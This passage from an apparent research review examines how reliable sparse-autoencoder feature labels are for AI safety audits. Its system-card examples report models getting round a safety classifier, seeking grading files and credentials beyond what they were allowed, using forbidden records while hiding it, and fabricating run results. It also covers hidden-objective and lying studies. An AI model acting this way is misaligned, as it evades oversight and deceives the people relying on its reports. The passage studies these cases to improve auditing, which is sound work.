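Lin and Chanin (2026) turned an NLA into a labeler by giving its verbalizer an SAE feature's vector in place of an activation (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on Neuronpedia's blog). The resulting labels were sometimes reasonable and matched the top-activating texts. The method needs no examples, and the verbalizer writes only one short text per feature. But Lin and Chanin call the method "super unscientific" and don't know why it works. The verbalizer was trained on whole activations, which combine dozens of features, so a single feature's vector is an unusual input. SAEVerbalizer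 avoids this mismatch because it is trained on feature vectors.

Lin and Chanin also tried to score ordinary labels with the NLA. In one method, they used the reconstructor to turn each label into a vector and compared it with the feature's vector. Almost every label scored very badly, perhaps because of the same mismatch. Comparing the label with the verbalizer's text worked better, but this tests whether two LLM-written descriptions agree, so a wrong label would score well if both contained the same error. In the 40-feature experiment on Gemma 3, labels based on NLA descriptions did no better than ordinary ones.

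### Sending each feature to a suitable labeler

It makes little sense to treat features that need only a token list the same way as features that no explainer can label. *How a failed experiment broke (and fixed) my view on feature labels* proposes first sorting features into four types. "Input" features are clear from the firing token and those just before it, and "output" features are clear from the tokens that follow. "Cross" features are clear only from both sets of tokens together, and "obscure" features cannot be labeled at all.

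The sorting uses a correlation score. For each of a feature's $n$ strongest examples, take a window $w_i$ of tokens around the place where the feature fires most, and turn it into a vector $E(w_i)$ with a small sentence encoder. The score is the average similarity over all pairs of windows:

$$C = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} \cos\big(E(w_i), E(w_j)\big).$$

1. Compute $C$ for the window up to the firing token and for the window after it. If either score reaches a threshold $\tau$, a token counter or a small LLM writes the label.
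2. If neither does, compute $C$ for a window that covers both sides. If that reaches $\tau$, a frontier LLM writes the label.
3. Send the remaining features to a person, with NLA descriptions as an aid where an NLA exists.

When the idea was published, its author called it "yet untested" and did not specify the threshold or the window sizes. A few invented cases show how it could fail. For the feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "can't", a window containing only the firing token gives a perfect score of 1. The feature then goes to the token counter, which labels it "stop", with a precision of 0.10. Similar windows show that the examples share a token, but that token alone may not be enough to make the feature fire.

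The opposite error affects features with two clear triggers. Suppose a feature fires on "Monday" in five of its ten top examples and on "guitar" in the other five, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0.1 between them. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are within a group, so $C = (20 + 2.5)/45 = 0.5$. With a threshold of 0.7, the feature would miss the first tier, although a token counter could list both words. The $R^2$ of a token lookup table would sort both cases correctly, since it is 0.1 for the "stop" feature and would be close to 1 here if the feature fires equally on every use of the two words.

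Output features have a different problem, because the words that follow in the corpus aren't necessarily words that the feature promotes. "York" often follows "New" whatever a given feature does. The post suggests also looking at the promoted tokens, but only after the sorting, when writing the label.

The human tier could also be very large. If 45% of the features in a 262,000-feature SAE were obscure, about the share that Kim and colleagues' experts called noisy, a person would have to read about 118,000 features. Choi and colleagues' expert needed 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that rate, the reading would take about 7,000 hours, and many of the features may have no pattern to find. The plan is more realistic for a single graph of a model's computation, which is what the author had in mind.

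A fair test would have the token counter, the LLM and a person each label every feature in the sample, regardless of its score. Otherwise, good results in the first tier might only mean that those features were easy to label. Researchers could then count how often the score leads to the cheapest method whose label is about as good as the best one. They could also compare the scheme with using only the counter, using only the LLM, and assigning features to methods at random in the same proportions.

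Researchers should choose the threshold and windows on one set of features and report results on another, preferably across several layers, because token lists work best near a model's first and last layers. The test texts should cover the whole activation range and include hard negatives, and labels of output features should also be tested by steering. The judge should be a model that wrote none of the labels. Including a few features with known meanings and a few from an untrained SAE would show whether the scoring works.

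Forty features would be too few to detect a five-point drop in the pass rate from cheaper labeling. If 70% of labels pass, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 40 features and 2.3 with 400.

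## Whether a safety audit can rely on cheap labels

A safety audit looks for dangerous tendencies in a model, such as deceiving users or pursuing a hidden goal. Auditors can use feature labels to search for worrying features, interpret a feature that fired during a suspicious answer, or argue that a dangerous feature is absent. A label good enough for a search can be far too weak for the other two uses.

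### What each use requires

An auditor who searches a list of labels for "deception" or "sabotage" needs the search to have high recall, that is, to find a large share of the relevant features. Each false hit takes a few minutes to check, but the auditor has no reason to go back to a feature that the search missed.

Interpreting a feature that fired requires precision, meaning that deception should be present when a "deception" feature fires. This treats the feature as the detector, as FADE's purity measure does, so precision here is the label's recall in the scoring terms used earlier. The label also has to be specific. "Deception" fits a feature that fires on spy novels, questions about fraud and the model's own lies, but only the lies count against the model.

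To claim that a dangerous concept is absent, an audit needs almost perfect recall at four steps, only one of which is labeling. The SAE must have learned the concept as a feature, the test texts must make that feature fire, the label must describe it, and the search must find the label. If each step works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the audit finds $0.9^4$, or 66%, of such concepts. Perfect labels would raise that only to 73%.

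The choice of SAE alone can determine whether an audit finds safety-relevant features. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained six SAEs on layer 17 of a small Qwen model and counted the features specific to pornography, politics, violence or terror. One SAE, which let 200 features be active at once, had 1,160 such features, while another, which let 2,000 be active, had none. Even with flawless labels, an auditor who had only the second SAE could have wrongly concluded that the model had no such features.

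Published lists of labels can also have gaps. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 features in an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B from the company Goodfire. They suggest that the rest may be missing because Goodfire removed "a significant portion of harmful features". If so, an auditor who searched the list for harmful features would miss the ones Goodfire removed.

### A search through 100,000 labels

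Suppose an SAE has 100,000 features, of which 20 are relevant to the audit. The labels lead the search to half of the relevant features, and they wrongly flag 0.5% of the others. The search then returns

$$0.5 \times 20 + 0.005 \times 99{,}980 \approx 10 + 500 = 510$$

features, and only one hit in 51 is relevant. This is still a useful result. At 3.6 minutes per feature, the pace of the expert who described neurons for Choi and colleagues, a person could check the hits in about 31 hours, while reading all 100,000 features would take 6,000.

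The ten relevant features the search missed are a bigger problem, because checking the hits more carefully won't recover them. A second set of labels might, especially if it uses different evidence, such as output tokens in addition to keywords from activating texts. The table assumes that both sets have the error rates above and make their mistakes independently.

| Features to review | Relevant features found | False hits | Relevant share of hits |
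|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by one set of labels | 10 of 20 | 500 | 2.0% |
| Flagged by either set | 15 of 20 | 997 | 1.5% |
| Flagged by both sets | 5 of 20 | 2.5 | 67% |

An auditor searching for relevant features should review any feature that either set of labels flags. Requiring both sets to agree produces a short, impressive list but misses three quarters of the relevant features. Real labelers that read the same top-activating examples will make many of the same mistakes, so adding a second labeler would help less than the table suggests.

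### The limit of spot checks

An auditor might justify a list of labels by checking a random sample. Suppose the auditor checks 300 labels and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{300}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. The sample therefore rules out error rates much above 1% with 95% confidence. But a 1% error rate across 100,000 features would still mean 1,000 wrong labels, which could include those of all 20 relevant features.

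There is only about a 6% chance that the sample of 300 contains any of the 20 relevant features. To show with the same confidence that fewer than ten labels are wrong, the auditor would have to check about 26,000 labels and find no errors.

An error-free sample of 300 would also be surprising, because experts judged only about half of the features in one Gemma SAE to be well explained. Spot checks are more useful for estimating a moderate error rate than for showing that rare errors don't exist. They are also of little use for estimating recall on a particular topic, which requires a set of features already known to be relevant. Even with such a set, a search that finds 10 of 20 known features could have a true recall anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

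### An audit with a known answer

The clearest test of an audit is one where somebody knows what the auditors should find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

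The successful teams' techniques included SAEs, tests of the model's behavior and analysis of its training data. The result shows that features can contribute to a real discovery, but not how accurate the labels had to be. The teams could check their leads against the training data, so a misleading label would mostly have wasted their time. An outside auditor without the training data is less protected against bad labels.

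### Feature labels in system cards

Anthropic's system cards contain the most detailed published examples of feature labels in real safety assessments. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, researchers used an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They started from a list of concepts, including deception, distress and awareness of being tested, and used pairs of contrasting texts to find matching features. The features' names therefore came partly from labeled data, as in the matching methods described earlier. The figures support the names with top-activating examples and promoted tokens, which are both cheap labels, but don't give the names' precision or recall.

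In one test, a tool returned 492 as the answer to a math problem, but Opus 4.6 told the user that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether the model meant to deceive. They traced the answer with an attribution graph, a map of which features influenced which others. The model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that result influenced its answer more than the tool's result did.

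The labels were at least partly right. Deception features fired after the model gave its answer, and two other methods also suggested that the model recognized the report as false. But the features didn't explain why the model gave that answer. Better labels would not have prevented the mistake of treating an active "deception" feature as the cause of a deceptive answer, but the graph did.

A token list was more directly useful when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. A feature whose top promoted tokens include "Russia" and "Moscow" began firing early in the prompt, at the word "next" in "Mom is sleeping in the next room". An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, also mentioned Russian at that point. The token list was enough here because the claim was modest and a second method supported it.

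Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a larger search. Researchers recorded each chosen feature's highest activation in each sampled training transcript. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts, and the researchers removed groups where the feature had fired for uninteresting reasons, such as the model reading about deception or writing fiction. People reviewed the most concerning remaining groups.

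This filtering matters because the threshold guarantees false alarms. Each feature flags about 1% of ordinary transcripts, so 50 independent features would together flag about 40% of them. The search still found real problems. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature fired while the model looked for and found files containing the grading criteria. Approximate labels were good enough here because a reader could see in the transcript what the model had done.

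The model's attitude was harder to interpret. A safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script, and the model planned a way around the classifier. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired. Anthropic concluded that these features tracked the act of getting around a check rather than a belief that doing so was wrong. Another method, which puts activations into words, suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. An accurate "policy violation" label could therefore still leave an auditor unsure whether the model knew it was misbehaving.

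In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that its interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware that its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. A feature that fires on risky actions would be consistent with this awareness but wouldn't establish it alone.

### When amplifying a feature has the opposite effect

Researchers also tested a Mythos Preview feature called "unsafe and risky code", which had fired while the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it. Amplifying the feature made the model search less, though a reader might expect it to search harder. Often the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Turning the feature down also reduced the search, but in that case the model never considered searching memory and tried ordinary methods.

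In some other settings, amplifying a feature moderately increased the bad behavior, but amplifying it more strongly reduced it. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden action and a negative judgment of it. An auditor who tried only one strength could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the feature's effect, even if its label correctly described what activates it.

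Label scores are no substitute for this kind of test. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared how well an LLM could label their features with how well the features steered the model. The rank correlation (Kendall's $\tau$) was 0.298. Ignoring ties, this means that the SAE with the better labels was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When Wang and colleagues kept only the features that steer well, the correlation vanished. Good labels are therefore weak evidence of control over the output. The study compared whole SAEs, so it doesn't show how well a single label's score predicts that feature's effect.

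### Drawing conclusions from silence

In another Mythos Preview episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, saw the answer and used it without telling the user. It also widened its confidence interval to look less suspicious. No concerning features were active when it wrote the search, which suggested to Anthropic that the access was accidental.

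When the features don't fire, the strength of that evidence depends on how often they would have fired if the model had acted on purpose. Suppose they would fire in 60% of deliberate cases and 5% of accidents. Observing that they didn't fire then multiplies the odds of a deliberate act by 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. An auditor who started with a 50% probability that the act was deliberate would lower it to about 30%. If the features would fire in only 10% of deliberate cases and still 5% of accidents, the auditor would lower it only to about 49%.

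In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found that features labeled for deception can stay inactive during obvious lies. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the villains. Each model read an invented record of the game so far and had to answer when the other players asked which side it was on. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once.

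The researchers then looked at features in a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2. Features with the automatic labels "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one of the expected features, labeled "secrecy in interactions", fired reliably. They also turned more than 100 deception-related features of Llama 3.3 70B up and down, but the model kept lying. Steering a feature about bananas in a similar way did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool could work.

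Bad labels are one explanation. The features may respond to text *about* deception, in which case the label "deception" is too broad for this use. The SAE may also have no single feature for strategic lying, in which case no labeler could have helped. In the Llama test, the researchers found their features by searching Goodfire's labels, so they couldn't have found any harmful features that Goodfire had removed. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. It is also small, with 2 to 30 games per model, and DeLeeuw and colleagues call the findings preliminary. But it shows that an auditor shouldn't treat an inactive "deception" feature as evidence of honesty without first testing the feature on known lies.

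A second experiment in the same article used features without relying on their labels. The researchers gave Llama models 149 prompts about insider trading and compared average activations between answers that made the illegal trade and answers that refused. The activations clearly separated the two groups, but this is less encouraging because the answers themselves were so different. Two of the four features they list as most distinctive are labeled "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", which could reflect only that one group of answers contained trades. Separating honest and dishonest answers that look alike would be a better test.

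### Databases of safety features

A ready-made database of features could save auditors from searching a whole SAE. Weng and colleagues built one with 2,059 features in the four subject areas mentioned above. They took queries about a sensitive topic and had an LLM rewrite each one to remove the topic but change as little else as possible. A feature was a candidate if it fired on some of the original queries and rarely on the rewritten ones. They set a low threshold for recall, since a feature may cover only part of a topic, and a high one for precision.

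These pairs work as hard negatives, so the filter is stricter than a comparison with random text. But its precision still depends on the pairs containing equal numbers of sensitive and harmless queries. A feature that fires on 20% of queries about terrorism and 1% of other queries has a precision of 95% on the pairs, but only about 2% if one real query in 1,000 is about terrorism.

A reasoning model then wrote a label for each candidate, and the labels were scored by simulation. For the SAE with the most safety features, the average correlation between predicted and true activations was 0.29. Three other SAEs had average scores between 0.34 and 0.38, but fewer than half as many safety features. A larger database with weaker labels makes sense for a search, but it is a poor basis for interpreting a single firing of a feature unless the auditor checks that feature's score and examples.

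The query pairs may be more useful to an auditor than the explainer's sentences. Each pair records that a feature fired on a sensitive query and not on a nearly identical harmless one, so the auditor does not have to trust the explainer's wording.

### Too many labels to read

Even accurate labels can overwhelm an auditor. An SAE with 100 active features per token produces 50,000 activations on a 500-token answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes studying transcripts this way as "unwieldy", partly because many features concern syntax or particular words.

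Researchers tried averaging the model's activations over a whole conversation turn and training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the averages, which leaves only about 100 features to read for the turn. In one example, a model claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The strongest ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. An LLM judge preferred the averaged features as a description of the turn 77% of the time. However, the right turn could be picked out of ten from the averaged features only 74% of the time, compared with 95% for ordinary features, because averaging loses detail. The researchers call this work preliminary.

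By September 2026, Anthropic was using a different tool for this part of its assessment, a natural language autoencoder that describes activations directly. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a Claude-based investigator uses the autoencoder to help it read suspicious transcripts. In one case, the model told a user that one version of a game program had won "in my runs", although it had never run the program. The autoencoder described the passage as fabricated. The investigator can read these descriptions instead of searching thousands of labels, but still has to check them for invented details.

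### A procedure an auditor can defend

An audit can use labels to find possible problems and then check them against the model's responses, much as Jiang and colleagues did when comparing the outputs of different models. They first ranked features by how much their frequency differed between models, which requires no labels. They then relabeled the top 200, had an LLM summarize the new labels as proposed differences, and had an LLM check each proposal against every response. A wrong label could still hide a difference or waste a check, but the final claim was based on the responses.

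1. *Search widely with cheap labels.* Combine labels based on inputs with labels based on outputs, and keep features that either kind flags. Put features without a readable label in a separate group instead of dropping them.
2. *Estimate what the search missed.* Find relevant features in a second way, such as with contrasting pairs of texts, and count the overlap. If the label search finds 10, the pairs find 12 and 6 are on both lists, the total is roughly $10 \times 12 / 6 = 20$. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. The estimate is too low if both methods tend to find the same easy features.
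3. *Test the hits on hard negatives.* For deception, these should include fiction about liars, questions about fraud and honest answers on the same subjects. If this test kept nine of the ten relevant hits in the earlier example and 5% of the 500 false ones, 34 features would remain, about a quarter of them relevant.
4. *Intervene before claiming an effect.* Turn each remaining feature up and down at several strengths, and do the same to unrelated features that fire about as strongly. Wang and colleagues offer an inexpensive way to decide where to start, which is to measure how much amplifying a feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Choosing features this way improved steering scores by about 53% over the best earlier method of the same kind.
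5. *Publish the error rates.* Report how many features had no label, how many known features the search found, how many hits failed the later tests, and the uncertainty in each number.

Publishing a score for every label is practical. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* scores each description on 50 documents and keeps only features with a rank correlation above 0.7. On one set of unfamiliar texts, this filtering lowered the best detector's AUROC only slightly, from 0.959 to 0.953. With SAEs not adapted to the task, AUROC fell from 0.942 to 0.882. With only 50 documents, a measured correlation of 0.7 is also consistent with a true value from roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

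A safety audit shouldn't discard features with low scores. A text detector can discard many features and still work because others carry similar information, but in an audit, the one dangerous feature might be among those with a bad label. The auditor should send low-scoring features to another labeler or a person and report how many remain unexplained.

Outsiders also need enough published evidence to test an interpretation. Peiris points out in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) that the Mythos Preview card doesn't report SAE features and emotion vectors together for the episodes most relevant to alignment. Emotion vectors are directions that researchers derive from stories about characters with particular feelings. Reporting both together could help show whether the vectors track something like an emotion or only the kind of situation the model is in.

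An auditor who follows all these steps can defend a claim such as "this feature fires on these texts and changes the model's answers in this way". The most the auditor can claim about absence is that a particular search of a particular SAE found no dangerous feature, and that the same search found a stated share of the features already known to be relevant. Even this claim assumes, as every label does, that the model has not been altered to mislead interpretability tools.
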